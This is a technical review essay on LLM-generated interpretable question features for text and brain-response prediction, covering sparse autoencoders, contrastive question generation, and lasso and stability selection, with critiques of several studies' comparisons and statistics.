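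Zhong and colleagues tested the method on collections where people had already labelled the topics. They measured the match with the F1 score, which combines the share of a topic's texts that a predicate picks out with the share of the texts it picks out that belong to the topic. A perfect match scores 1. On encyclopaedia entries, the method recovered the "athlete" category almost perfectly under the name "sports" (0.98). But its closest match for "artist" was "music" (0.37), and a single predicate about species of plant or animal was the closest match for both "plant" (0.68) and "animal" (0.65). In that last case, one direction merged two neighbouring topics, which may still be a reasonable way to divide the collection.

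In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025), Movva, Peng and colleagues also start from embeddings, but they look for candidate patterns before considering what to predict. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reconstruct its input from a list of features, only a few of which can be active at once. This restriction tends to make each feature specialise in something recognisable. Their method, HypotheSAEs, trains a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of a whole collection, then uses sparse regression to select the features that predict a target, such as clicks on a headline.

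GPT-4o then reads ten texts that activate a selected feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and describes what distinguishes them. It does this several times. A smaller model checks each description on 200 other texts, and the program keeps the description that best separates strong from weak activation. One feature in a collection of headlines was described as "mentions being surprised or shocked", which is easy to turn into a yes/no question.

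The wording can lose some of what made the feature useful, and Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much. Suppose the target $Y$ lies between 0 and 1. Let $Z$ be 1 when the feature is active and $\hat Z$ be 1 when the description applies. Define $S(Z)$ as the difference in the average of $Y$ between texts where $Z$ is 1 and texts where it is 0, ignoring the sign, and $S(\hat Z)$ in the same way. Then

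$$S(\hat Z) \ \ge\ S(Z) - \frac{1 - \min(\text{recall}, \text{precision})}{\min(P[\hat Z = 0],\, P[Z = 0])}.$$

Recall is how often the description applies when the feature is active, and precision is how often the feature is active when the description applies. Suppose 40% of headlines with an active feature do well, compared with 15% of the others, so $S(Z)$ is 0.25. If recall and precision are both 0.9 and the feature is active in 5% of headlines, the difference between headlines that fit the description and those that don't must be at least 0.25 − 0.1/0.95, or about 0.14. If recall and precision are both 0.75, a positive difference is no longer guaranteed. The description might still predict well, but we would have to test that separately.

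On headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress, 45 of 60 descriptions from HypotheSAEs were statistically significantly related to the target, compared with 24 for the best of three competing methods. HypotheSAEs also used less than a tenth as much compute as recent methods that rely on language models throughout, because it gets the values of all the features for a text from a single calculation instead of a separate language-model call for each question.

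The middle step can use any regression, and *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) uses one that accounts for other variables the researcher chooses. For example, someone studying restaurant ratings could look for features that predict the rating among restaurants with similar prices.

### Which approach finds better questions?

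Feng and colleagues provide the most useful direct comparison. They applied several approaches to the same data, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. One task was to identify bird species in photographs. A list of 370 features that a language model suggested from general knowledge gave 55.5% accuracy. Having the model write questions once, after seeing which phrases predicted the species, gave 64.0%, and BC-LLM reached 68.0%. A loop that added questions based on errors, as Text Bottleneck Models do, reached 53.8%.

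On the hospital readmission task, the error-driven loop again did no better than writing questions once from the phrases. Both scored 0.59 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking of patients gives 1, while BC-LLM scored 0.64. The margins of error overlap, and Feng and colleagues were comparing their own method with their own version of a rival method. Still, the results suggest that learning from errors isn't enough to make a loop worthwhile. Feng and colleagues attribute the weak performance to two causes: the language model is given only a few misclassified texts in each round, and the loop can't revise earlier questions. Newer language models can read far more text at once, which should help with the first problem, although Movva and colleagues think that limited reasoning, as well as limits on input length, prevents models from learning from many examples.

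The approaches also differ in what they are likely to miss. A prompt that only describes the task produces broad, familiar questions and misses peculiarities of the collection that aren't apparent from the description. A loop based on errors can find a fine distinction between two similar reviews, but not a weak pattern spread over thousands of texts, because no sample of 20 would reveal it. BC-LLM uses all the texts, but only through short phrases, which Feng and colleagues acknowledge can be an incomplete summary. Such phrases easily capture a topic like diabetes but may miss irony or grammatical complexity, which was among the subjects of the 29 questions that Benara and colleagues kept.

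Methods that begin with embeddings can use the whole collection and find patterns nobody had thought of. In *Position* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful for finding such patterns, even if other tools work better for concepts that researchers can already name. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared chatbots' replies and found, among other differences, that those from GPT-OSS-120B more often contained corrupted characters, which few people would think to ask about.

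However, a pattern that the embedding doesn't record can't become a question this way. The descriptions can also be unwieldy. One from the same comparison covers a polite offer of further help, its usual position at the end of the reply, and the possibility that it follows a refusal. If this became a yes/no question, the answerer wouldn't be sure how many conditions have to hold, and a reader wouldn't be sure what a yes means.

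## How are questions generated by contrasting groups of texts?

HypotheSAEs describes a feature by having a language model compare two groups of texts. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, by Sun, Huang and colleagues, introduces Contrastive Question Generation (CQG). CQG uses the same kind of comparison to write an entire pool of questions, without any clicks, labels or brain responses to predict.

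### The complaint about prompting with examples

Sun and colleagues object that the questions Benara and colleagues' approach produces are too generic to capture fine differences between texts, and that too many of them get a yes for text after text. This could happen because a language model reads a mixed handful of articles and writes questions about their properties, and nothing in the prompt rules out questions whose answer is always yes. The model can propose "Does the article provide information?", but that question's column in the answer matrix would contain only 1s, which can't separate any two texts.

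The objection about yeses holds only in relative terms, because most answers are no under either method. In a test sample, about 17% of the answers to Sun and colleagues' own version of the example-based questions were yes, compared with 12% for CQG. The difference is larger for pairs of texts. On average, two sentences both get a yes on 13.8% of the example-based questions and 4.7% of the CQG questions, so a reader has fewer shared yeses to look through with CQG.

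### From clusters to questions

CQG aims for discriminative questions, which get a yes for one group of texts and a no for the others. In the main experiment, it worked as follows:

1. An encoder, which is a model that produces black-box embeddings, turned every text in a large collection into a vector. The encoder was AnglE, and the collection, MEDI2, contained 6.8 million texts after cleaning.
2. A standard algorithm called k-means divided the vectors into 5,000 clusters of texts with similar embeddings.
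3. For each cluster, the program drew 6 positives from the cluster itself, 18 hard negatives from the three nearest clusters, and 18 easy negatives from the remaining clusters.
4. GPT-4o-mini read these 42 texts and wrote ten short questions. Its instructions were that every positive should get a yes and every negative a no.

Sun and colleagues illustrate the idea with animals. Suppose the positives are a whale and a dolphin, and the other groups are shark and ray, giraffe and deer, and eagle and hawk. "Does it live in water?" and "Is it a mammal?" are both too broad, because the first also gets a yes for the shark and ray, and the second for the giraffe and deer. "Does the animal use echolocation to navigate and hunt?" gets a yes only for the dolphin and the whale, provided it is a toothed whale, since baleen whales don't echolocate. The question is also useful beyond these eight animals,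 since it gets a yes for a bat.

The shark is a hard negative here, and the giraffe and the eagle are easy ones. Without the shark, "Does it live in water?" would pass, so hard negatives push the language model towards finer distinctions. Easy negatives keep the questions meaningful across the whole collection. Without them, a question that separates whales from sharks might also be true of most land animals.

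The prompt also discourages "and" and "or", because in early trials the language model tended to satisfy the instructions by joining two conditions instead of finding a deeper difference. The rule doesn't prevent this entirely. In the animal example, another question, "Is the animal a marine mammal?", combines the two overly broad questions without using "and".

### Testing the questions and removing duplicates

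A language model doesn't always follow its instructions, and 42 texts are a small sample. The program therefore tests every question on new texts, called probes: five from the question's own cluster, three from neighbouring clusters and two from elsewhere. GPT-4o-mini answers the question for each probe, and the program calculates

$$\text{quality} = \frac{\text{yes answers on positive probes}}{\text{number of positive probes}} - \frac{\text{yes answers on negative probes}}{\text{number of negative probes}}.$$

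If the answer to a question is yes for 4 of the 5 positive probes and 1 of the 5 negative probes, the question's quality is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A perfect question scores 1, and a question whose answer is yes for every text scores 0.

Ten probes measure a question's score only roughly. Suppose a question is true of 80% of the texts in its cluster and 20% of the negatives, so its score should be 0.6. The measured score then has a standard deviation of about 0.25, and results of 0.4 and 0.8 are both common. The program keeps up to four of the highest-scoring questions per cluster. Sun and colleagues mention no minimum score, so a cluster with ten poor questions can still contribute the best of them.

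To filter out duplicates, the encoder then turns each question into a vector, and the program calculates the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. If the similarity exceeds 0.8, the program drops the later question. Oda and colleagues, who rebuilt the method, instead drop the question with the lower quality score, which seems more sensible. Because both versions compare the questions and not their answers, they might treat a question about high blood pressure as a duplicate of one about low blood pressure, and they can keep two questions that look different but always get the same answer.

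The 5,000 clusters produced about 50,000 questions, of which 9,614 remained. Writing the questions cost $2.52 and probing them cost $1.92, so CQG is far cheaper than consulting a radiologist.

Some of the surviving questions are strange because they are about what a text lacks. For the lung cancer patient whose case Tang and colleagues used as an example, one of the three highest-scoring CQG questions was "Is the article devoid of promoting extreme diets or quick fixes?" Oda and colleagues print a similar one about the absence of alarming or unsafe conditions. Such questions probably come from a weakness in the contrast. If the positives are sober articles about nutrition and the hard negatives promote fad diets, a question about the absence of fad diets separates them perfectly, but the answer is also yes for nearly every other text. The answer would be yes for all five positive probes,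 none of the three hard negatives and both easy negatives, so the question's quality would be 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, the same as in the calculation above.

Many questions also seem to fit their own cluster loosely. To train a cheaper model to answer the questions, Sun and colleagues collected answers to each question for 1,000 texts, half of them from the question's own cluster. Only about 12% of the answers were yes. Even if every yes came from the question's own cluster, fewer than a quarter of the texts sampled from that cluster would have received one. This estimate assumes that the researchers drew the texts exactly as they describe, and grouping the questions into prompts could also have changed the mix of texts. If the estimate is right, many questions describe the cluster less well than they describe the six positives the language model was given.

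### How well do the questions perform?

Sun and colleagues compared CQG with their version of the example-based questions on sentence similarity, retrieval and clustering, using seven datasets for each. The sentence similarity score is the rank correlation between the similarity of two sentences' answer vectors and people's ratings of how similar the sentences are. The retrieval score is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. The clustering score measures how well automatic groups match known categories. All scores are multiplied by 100.

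| Representation | Sentence similarity | Retrieval | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example-based questions | 65.20 | 19.08 | 29.02 |
| CQG questions | 77.60 | 32.78 | 35.48 |
| BM25 | – | 48.03 | – |
| AnglE | 85.93 | 59.80 | 42.11 |
| OpenAI's embedding | 82.31 | 61.91 | 43.07 |

The 2024 preprint gives slightly different retrieval averages: 30.30 for CQG, 17.03 for the example-based questions, 47.97 for BM25 and 62.14 for OpenAI's embedding. Only the results on the dataset that matches news headlines to articles changed before publication.

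CQG questions do better than the example-based ones on every kind of task, and on sentence similarity they come fairly close to the black-box embeddings. But on retrieval, BM25, a decades-old formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, beats the CQG questions by 15 points, and OpenAI's embedding beats them by 29. The OpenAI model, text-embedding-ada-002, dates from 2022, and better black-box embeddings exist now.

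The results on individual datasets suggest why retrieval is hard. CQG nearly matched BM25 at finding a counterargument to a given argument (47.75 against 49.28), but scored far lower at finding scientific papers relevant to a specific claim (32.80 against 68.70). Even simple counts of word fragments scored 47.36 on the second task. Finding papers relevant to a claim about a particular protein requires matching the protein's name, and a set of fewer than 10,000 questions can't cover every name a searcher might use.

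### Was the comparison fair?

The example-based set scored lower even though it had 10,654 questions, about 11% more than the 9,614 in the CQG set, so a shortage of questions can't explain the difference. A trained model of the same design answered both sets.

In other respects the comparison favoured CQG. Benara and colleagues select questions for a particular problem, such as predicting brain responses to stories, whereas these tasks need one set of questions for texts of every kind. Sun and colleagues adapted one of the six original prompts and ran it 5,000 times, each time with 42 texts drawn at random from the whole collection. A language model asked to describe properties of 42 unrelated texts will naturally write general questions. The sample questions in the prompt came from Benara and colleagues' work on stories, although most of the collection isn't narrative.

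The wording also changed, from "specific, non-overlapping" questions in the original prompt to "diverse insightful" ones in the adapted prompt. It's odd to criticise the questions as too generic after removing the word "specific" from the prompt. The duplicate filter for this set was also more lenient, with a threshold of 0.925 instead of 0.8, so more near-duplicates probably remained.

Sun and colleagues tested whether pruning would improve the example-based questions. They had a language model select the best 10% to 90% of them, and no selection beat the full set's average of 65.20 on sentence similarity. But their prompt told the model to favour questions "general enough to apply to various texts", which is nearly the opposite of what CQG rewards.

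Oda and colleagues obtained similar scores for CQG. Their version kept more than four questions per cluster where the duplicate filter allowed, which gave 16,419 questions. It scored 79.28 on sentence similarity and 38.16 on clustering. On six retrieval datasets, it scored 30.93, compared with 29.97 for the original. However, they took the scores for the example-based questions from Sun and colleagues, so their results confirm CQG's performance but not the size of its advantage.

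Tang and colleagues compared the two methods on biomedical texts. CQG again scored higher, with 26.40 against 17.86 on retrieval and 41.07 against 33.87 on clustering. It also scored higher on biomedical sentence similarity, with 54.97 against 46.43, but plain word counts beat both methods with 68.78. Questions that distinguish the topics of a general collection are apparently too coarse for sentences from a single field.

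### Is the contrast responsible?

CQG differs from example-based prompting in at least two ways. It shows the language model a coherent group of texts instead of a random mixture, and it shows the model other texts to contrast with that group. Sun and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and measured the effect on sentence similarity:

| Version of CQG | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 77.60 |
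| No negative texts in the prompt | 76.57 |
| No probing | 76.01 |
| One kind of negative removed | 76.26 |
| The other kind removed | 75.26 |

The last two rows have vague labels because the paper is inconsistent. The larger drop comes from removing hard negatives according to its table, but from removing easy ones according to its text. These results therefore don't show which kind matters more.

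More importantly, removing all negative texts from the prompt lowers the score by only about 1 point. The prompt then contains only the positive texts and an instruction that general articles should get a no. CQG's full advantage over the example-based questions is 12.4 points, so more than 90% of it remains without the contrast that the method is named for.

Contrast may still help, because the instruction still mentions other articles and probing presumably still used negative texts to choose among the questions. No experiment removed both the negatives and the probing. But the results suggest that the questions are specific mainly because of clustering, since six articles about the same subject already tend to produce specific questions. A simple test would be to give the example-based prompt texts from one cluster at a time, but Sun and colleagues report no such experiment.

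### Dependence on the clustering model

If clustering matters this much, so does the encoder that produces the clusters. CQG also uses the encoder to decide which clusters are neighbours, recognise duplicate questions, and supply the input for the trained answerer.

The clusters limit which questions the language model can generate under the prompt. Sun and colleagues use two sentences about Apple that differ only by a negation to show the weakness of older embeddings that combine the vectors of individual words. In one sentence, most people like Apple, and in the other they don't. If an encoder gives the sentences nearly the same vector, they will be in the same cluster, and both may appear among the positives. The prompt then rules out a question about whether people like Apple, because the answer would be yes for one and no for the other, even if the language model can tell the sentences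 apart.

CQG's quality score also favours properties that distinguish one cluster from the rest over properties that vary within every cluster. Suppose half the texts in every cluster are in the first person. "Is the text in the first person?" would then get a yes on about half the positive probes and half the negative ones, so its expected quality would be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Yet the question divides the whole collection evenly and would separate many pairs of texts about the same subject.

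This argument rests on the method's design, and none of these papers tests it directly. The closest test replaced AnglE with two other encoders of similar size that also rank highly on standard benchmarks. The average score for sentence similarity fell from 77.60 to 72.18 with one and 70.39 with the other, a larger drop than removing any single part of CQG caused. Oda and colleagues kept AnglE but changed the clustering, repeatedly splitting 40 broad clusters until they had 4,996 narrow ones, and the score barely changed (79.27 compared with 79.28). The choice of encoder therefore matters much more than the clustering procedure. But changing the encoder affects the answers as well as the questions, so the drop could come from worse answers to equally good questions.

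Scores on classification tasks, in which a simple classifier learns to predict a label from the representation, give another hint. On judging whether an Amazon review is positive, the CQG questions reached 93.7% accuracy, slightly above AnglE's own 92.8%. Sentiment varies within many subjects, so this is some evidence against the worry, at least for a property that the encoder captures strongly. But the CQG questions reached only 62.6% on recognising sentences in reviews that describe something that didn't happen, such as "I wish it had a zip." AnglE reached 75.6% and counts of word fragments reached 78.9%, so the information was available in the embedding but the questions didn't recover it. This fits the argument that CQG would miss a grammatical property that cuts across subjects. However, clustering can't be the whole explanation, because the example-based questions didn't come from clusters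 and scored even lower, at 59.8%.

Other work confirms that the questions lose much of the information the encoder captures. *LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) used the same collection and encoder but represented each text by its similarity to 500 sample texts, called anchors, chosen to lie far apart in the embedding space. This representation scored 82.82 on sentence similarity and 46.68 on six retrieval datasets, where CQG scored 77.60 and 29.97. Part of the difference may arise because similarities can take any value in a range, while the answers are only 0 or 1.

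The anchors are much harder to read, as Wang and colleagues partly concede. Tang and colleagues found that the three anchors closest to the lung cancer patient's case included a passage about people born under the star sign Cancer.

Question generation still depends on an encoder when the prompt includes expert knowledge. Tang and colleagues take their medical concepts from clusters that a biomedical encoder has already formed. If the encoder puts two kinds of patient in the same cluster, their concepts go into the same list.

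A direct test would change only the encoder that forms the clusters and have the same language model answer every question. Researchers could then check whether the questions separate pairs of texts that people consider different but the encoder places close together. They could also form the groups without an encoder, since the prompt works with any two sets of texts. For brain data, the positives could be the sentences that produced the strongest responses in one region, and the hard negatives could be sentences on the same subjects that produced weak responses. The language model would then be more likely to generate questions about tense, negation or point of view, if the region responds to them.

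## How does sparse regression choose among hundreds of questions?

A pool of 674 questions produces an answer matrix with 674 columns, and ridge regression uses them all. It gives unhelpful questions small weights, but almost never exactly zero, so a reader still has to consider all 674 questions. To get a shorter list, researchers use sparse regression, which adds a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero, and then delete the questions with zero weight.

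### The lasso and the elastic net

The lasso penalises the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares. For a single output $y$, such as one voxel's responses, it minimises

$$\lVert y - V\theta \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|,$$

where $\theta_j$ is the weight of question $j$. Suppose the answers to one question are uncorrelated with the answers to all the others, and we scale its column so that the squares add up to 1. If least squares gives this question a positive weight $b$, ridge regression reduces it to $b/(1+\lambda)$, while the lasso subtracts $\lambda/2$ and stops at zero. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.36 under ridge and 0.30 under the lasso. A weight of 0.15 becomes 0.11 under ridge and exactly 0 under the lasso.

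The two penalties differ most for small weights. Reducing a weight from 0.01 to 0 lowers the ridge penalty by only $0.0001\lambda$, so even a tiny improvement in prediction justifies keeping the weight nonzero. The same change lowers the lasso penalty by $0.01\lambda$, as much as reducing a weight from 1.01 to 1.00.

A more direct approach would penalise the number of questions with nonzero weights. Meinshausen and Bühlmann explain in *Stability Selection* (2008) that this quickly becomes infeasible as the number of candidates grows, whereas the lasso problem is convex, so a computer can solve it without stopping at a false minimum. They also assume that all the columns are on the same scale, which matters for yes/no answers. A column has a standard deviation of about 0.1 if 1% of texts get a yes, and 0.5 if half do. Without rescaling, the rarer question needs a weight five times as large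 to change the predictions by the same typical amount, so it incurs five times the penalty.

Ridge regression divides the weight equally between two questions with identical answers. If the best combined weight is 0.8, these are some of the ways to divide it:

| Weights | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

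All three divisions give the same predictions and the same lasso penalty, so the lasso has no unique solution. Which question survives can depend on something as arbitrary as the order of the columns. The elastic net adds the two penalties together,

$$\lambda_1 \sum_j |\theta_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2,$$

and the squares again favour 0.4 and 0.4. It therefore keeps both questions or neither.

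Two wordings of a question rarely get exactly the same answers. The lasso tends to keep whichever wording fits the training data slightly better, because adding the other would then reduce the error very little. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved this for a simple case with two equally good, slightly noisy measurements of the same quantity. The lasso tends to select either measurement first with equal probability, and the next predictor to enter the model is something other than the second measurement.

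The elastic net is therefore poor at removing duplicate questions, though keeping them can improve prediction. Faletto and Bien also show that a suitable average of several noisy measurements predicts better than any one of them. If the answerer misjudges a sentence under one wording of a question but not the other, using both wordings reduces the error. However, the duplicates make the list longer without giving the reader more information.

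### One list for all the outputs

A separate lasso for each of the 100 summary components of the brain data would produce 100 lists, which together might include most of the pool. Benara and colleagues instead used the multi-task elastic net, which treats all of a question's weights as a group. If $\theta_j$ now stands for the whole row of weights for question $j$, one per component, the penalty is

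$$\lambda_1 \sum_j \lVert \theta_j \rVert + \lambda_2 \sum_j \lVert \theta_j \rVert^2, \qquad \lVert \theta_j \rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k \theta_{jk}^2}.$$

The first term pushes whole rows to zero, so the regression keeps a question for all the components or drops it for all of them. Once a question has a weight for one component, giving it a weight for another adds little to the penalty. For example, if its weight is 0.3 for one component and we add a weight of 0.1 for a second, the group penalty $\lVert \theta_j \rVert$ rises by only 0.016, from 0.3 to $\sqrt{0.10} \approx 0.316$, whereas the sum of absolute values used by separate lassos rises by 0.1.

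This favours questions that are useful in many places. A question with a weak relation of 0.05 to each of 100 components has a combined strength of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.05^2} = 0.5$, the same as a question with a relation of 0.5 to one component and none to the rest. A question that matters only to a small brain region is at a disadvantage, because a small region contributes little to components that summarise the whole cortex. In his *Open review of Singh, Antonello and colleagues* (2026), Samuel Nastase raises a related concern about that study, which also uses 100 components. He asks how much of the variation between voxels the components retain, perhaps 90% or perhaps 40%, and whether the reduction favours models with few features. He suggests refitting the models to the voxels themselves.

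### From 674 questions to 29

Benara and colleagues ran the multi-task elastic net with 20 penalty strengths between 0.001 and 1, each about 44% larger than the one before. Stronger penalties leave fewer questions. The researchers then fitted an ordinary ridge regression using only the remaining questions, which makes sense because the lasso part of the penalty also shrinks the weights of useful questions.

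*Crafting Interpretable Embeddings for Language Neuroscience by Asking LLMs Questions* compares the questions that sparse regression chose with Eng1000, an older set of 985 features that neuroscientists developed to predict brain responses to stories. Each feature records how often a word occurs alongside one particular other word. In one of the three listeners, 29 questions reached an average test correlation of 0.122, compared with 0.118 for all of Eng1000. The conference slides give the number of questions as 35, but the published paper and the preprint's appendix both give 29.

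It's impressive that so few questions do as well as 985 word statistics, but the advantage of 0.004 is too small to show that they do better. Benara and colleagues report standard errors below 0.001, which presumably reflect variation across voxels. Different stories could change the result by more than that, and only two were used for testing. They also appear to have chosen the number 29 from a plot of test correlation against the number of questions, at a point where the questions had already overtaken Eng1000. Choosing the number this way slightly inflates the result. This listener's responses were also the easiest of the three to predict, and no equivalent figure is available for the other two.

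Pruning lowered the test correlation. With the full pool, the same listener's correlation was 0.141 in one table and 0.136 in another, so the 29 questions, 4% of the pool, retain roughly 87% to 90% of the full-pool correlation.

The list contains the kind of duplicates an elastic net would keep. Besides the two nearly identical questions about location and the three about dialogue, it has three about sensations and two each about time, planning, physical movement and philosophical thoughts. Grouping these leaves about 20 distinct subjects.

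### Selecting on many random halves

A single run of the elastic net doesn't reveal which of the 29 questions would survive if the listeners had heard other stories. Meinshausen and Bühlmann developed stability selection to deal with this problem. With the lasso, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random half of the data.
2. Fit the lasso to that half, and record which questions have nonzero weights.
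3. Repeat this for about 100 random halves.
4. Keep every question that the lasso selected in at least a share $\pi$ of the halves, such as 90%.

When researchers try several penalties, they use each question's highest share under any of them. Repeating the regression requires no further answers from a language model, because the answer matrix already exists. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's estimates imply that, when there are more data points than questions, the repetition takes about 5.5 times as much computation as ten-fold cross-validation, the usual way to choose a penalty.

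"Stability Selection" tests its method on data about vitamin production in bacteria, with 115 samples and measurements of 4,088 genes. The researchers picked six genes at random from the 200 most strongly related to production and shuffled the values of all the others across the samples, so only those six could still have a real relation to production. When they chose the lasso's penalty by cross-validation, the model included 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, at least four of the six real genes stood out clearly from the shuffled ones. A penalty that predicts well can therefore let in many irrelevant variables, which matters more when the goal is the list of variables itself.

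### How many selections would be false?

Meinshausen and Bühlmann also derived a limit on the expected number of false selections. A selection is false if the question's true weight is zero, so that the question adds nothing once the useful questions are in the model. Let $p$ be the number of questions in the pool and $q$ the average number that the lasso selects in each half.

Suppose $p = 606$, $q = 35$ and $\pi = 0.9$. If the lasso does no worse than guessing and treats all useless questions alike, it selects any particular one in a random half with probability at most $35/606$, or 5.8%. Two halves with no data in common are independent, so the probability that it selects the question in both is at most 0.058², or 0.33%. To reach a share of 90% overall, a question must succeed in both halves of at least 80% of such pairs, since it can fail in at most 20% of them. A standard inequality,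 Markov's, limits the probability of this to $0.33\%/0.8$, or about 0.42%. With at most 606 useless questions, we should expect no more than about 2.5 false selections. In general, if $F$ is the number of false selections,

$$E[F] \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}.$$

The quantity is an expected count rather than a probability, so it can exceed one, as *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) notes. Keeping it to at most one with the same pool and threshold would require the lasso to select no more than 22 questions in each half. With $q = 35$ and a threshold of 0.6, the limit on the expected count rises to about 10. Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9 tend to give similar selections, even though the guarantee is four times weaker at 0.6 than at 0.9.

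These numbers are only illustrative, because $q$ isn't the length of the final list. If 35 questions each reach a share of at least 90%, they alone contribute at least 31.5 to $q$, and the questions that the lasso selects less often add to that. If $q$ were 60, the limit would be 7.4.

### Why brain data and overlapping questions strain the guarantee

The calculation assumes that the data points are independent, but neighboring points in a story are not. Consecutive ten-word stretches share nine words, and the blood-oxygen response spreads over several seconds. If the listener's mind wanders for a minute, a random split of the time points will put some of that minute in each half, and a useless question that happens to fit that minute can appear predictive in both. Splitting by whole stories would be safer because it would keep the whole minute in one half.

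The limit also assumes exchangeability, meaning that all the useless questions have the same chance of selection and depend on one another in the same way. This would hold if they were all equally correlated with one another and unrelated to the useful ones, which is very unlikely in a pool written by a language model. If "Does the text mention a place?" is useful, a redundant question about buildings has a much better chance of selection than one about arithmetic. Meinshausen and Bühlmann admit that the assumption is stronger than one would wish, though the limit held up well in their numerical examples.

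Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, avoid the problem by changing what they guarantee. They draw pairs of non-overlapping halves of the data, and limit the expected number of selected variables that the underlying method would rarely choose. According to *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022), their results require neither exchangeability nor the assumption that the method does no worse than guessing. Shah and Samworth argue that a precise definition of signal and noise variables doesn't help in understanding the procedure. This seems right for questions in plain English, because if two wordings get almost the same answers, it makes little sense to call one true and the other false. But the new guarantee is also less informative about the brain, because a question that the lasso rarely chooses isn't necessarily useless.

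Repeated selection can also pick the wrong question consistently. Suppose the response depends on whether a sentence mentions a place and whether it describes a journey. A question about railway stations might be selected in half after half because it overlaps with both, so one weight on it can partly replace separate weights on the other two. Its selection would be stable because it comes from this overlap rather than from noise. Meinshausen and Bühlmann therefore recommend a randomised lasso, which gives each question a different random penalty in every run. When the station question gets a heavy penalty, the two useful questions can replace it. In their example with two relevant predictors and one misleading one, this helped to keep the misleading one out.

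### Near-duplicates split the vote

Overlap can also eliminate a useful subject altogether. This table shows invented results from 100 random halves:

| Question | Halves in which the lasso selected it |
|---|---|
| Does the sentence describe a physical action? | 96 |
| Does the sentence express disbelief? | 91 |
| Does the sentence mention a specific place? | 52 |
| Does the sentence reference a specific place? | 48 |
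| Does the sentence mention the weather? | 7 |

The lasso selected exactly one of the two place questions in every half, so place is the most reliable subject in the table. But neither wording was selected often enough to reach even a 60% threshold, so the final set has no question about place. If the pool had contained only one of the wordings, the lasso would probably have selected it every time.

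Faletto and Bien showed the effect in simulations with 100 predictors. Ten were noisy measurements of the same important quantity, ten had real but weaker effects, and 80 were useless. Any one of the ten noisy measurements would have been the best single choice, but in a typical run many of the weaker predictors had higher selection shares. Stability selection then predicted new data worse than the plain lasso for most model sizes.

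To fix this, they group the near-duplicates and count how often the lasso selects at least one member of each group. In the table, the group of questions about place would score 100. They then replace each group with an average of its members, giving more weight to those selected more often. An average of two wordings about place is easy to interpret, but an average of questions about touch, texture and pain doesn't correspond to any single question. For a readable representation, it may be better to keep one question from each group. *Cluster Stability Selection* describes an earlier method that keeps only the member most strongly correlated with the response.

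### From 606 questions to 35

Singh and colleagues used stability selection to keep 35 questions. With these, the test correlation averaged 0.097 across three listeners, 13.9% above the best result for Eng1000. Most of the 35 fall loosely into a few categories: touch, visual and spatial information, numbers, planning, communication, and abstract beliefs or values.

Related questions evidently made the final list together, so vote splitting can't have been severe everywhere. Nastase's review calls the selection procedure an elastic net, and if Singh and colleagues did use one on each subsample, near-duplicates would have tended to be selected or dropped together. But we can't tell from the final list which subjects disappeared. One could check by grouping the 606 questions by the similarity of their answers and looking for groups that were selected often but have no member in the final set.

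The 0.097 for 35 questions in 2025 is not directly comparable with the 0.122 for 29 questions in 2024, because the 2024 figure comes from the most predictable listener and the 2025 figure is an average over three. Other parts of the analysis must have changed too. An advantage of 13.9% implies that Eng1000 scored about 0.085 in 2025, but in a 2024 table it averaged 0.097 for what appear to be the same three people.

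Percentage gains depend on how well the baseline did, so they don't solve the problem. Benara and colleagues report that the full pool of 674 questions beat Eng1000 by 26%, which matches the averages in their appendix, 0.116 for the questions and 0.092 for Eng1000. Another of their tables gives 0.114 and 0.097, an advantage of about 18%. We can't tell from these figures whether stability selection chooses better questions than a single elastic net. Testing that would require running both methods on the same question pool, people and stories.

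### Who pays for the selection data?

Choosing among hundreds of questions can make useless ones look useful. Suppose all 606 questions are useless, and we measure their correlation with a response over 100 independent texts. Each correlation will typically be about 0.1 away from zero by chance, and the largest will be around 0.3. If we tested the question with the largest correlation on the same 100 texts, it would appear to predict the response. Singh and colleagues avoided this error by testing on stories they had not used for selection or fitting.

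Singh and colleagues report that the 35 questions are especially valuable when brain data are scarce. With only five training stories per person, about 75 minutes, their model beat the best baseline, which used features from the language model LLaMA, by about 43%. But Nastase objects that, as he understands it, they chose the 35 questions using the full training data, about 20 hours for each of the original three listeners. He expects that a selection from the smaller training sets would be more biased and generalise less well.

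Twenty hours is 16 times as long as 75 minutes, so chance errors in the estimated correlations would be roughly four times as large with the smaller set. Each half of the data used in stability selection would also be under 40 minutes long. Many of the 35 questions might not stand out from the rest of the pool. Nastase adds that the percentage makes the gain sound bigger than it is. Reading from the graph, he puts the two correlations at roughly 0.015 and 0.025.

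Singh and colleagues also tested the 35 questions on five people whose data played no part in the selection, with about five hours of recordings each. This makes it unlikely that the questions merely suit peculiarities of the original three brains. The questions still have an advantage in data, though, because they reflect about 60 hours of recordings from other people. If the five also heard some of the stories used for selection, the questions may suit those stories particularly well. The reported percentages also appear to combine all eight people, which makes it hard to tell how large the gain was for the five added people.

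The objection is more serious for some claims than for others. Someone with 75 minutes of recordings from a new patient can legitimately reuse the published list of 35 questions, which came from a larger dataset, and the test on five new people supports doing so. The results don't support the claim that someone could choose an equally good set from the 606 questions with only 75 minutes of data.

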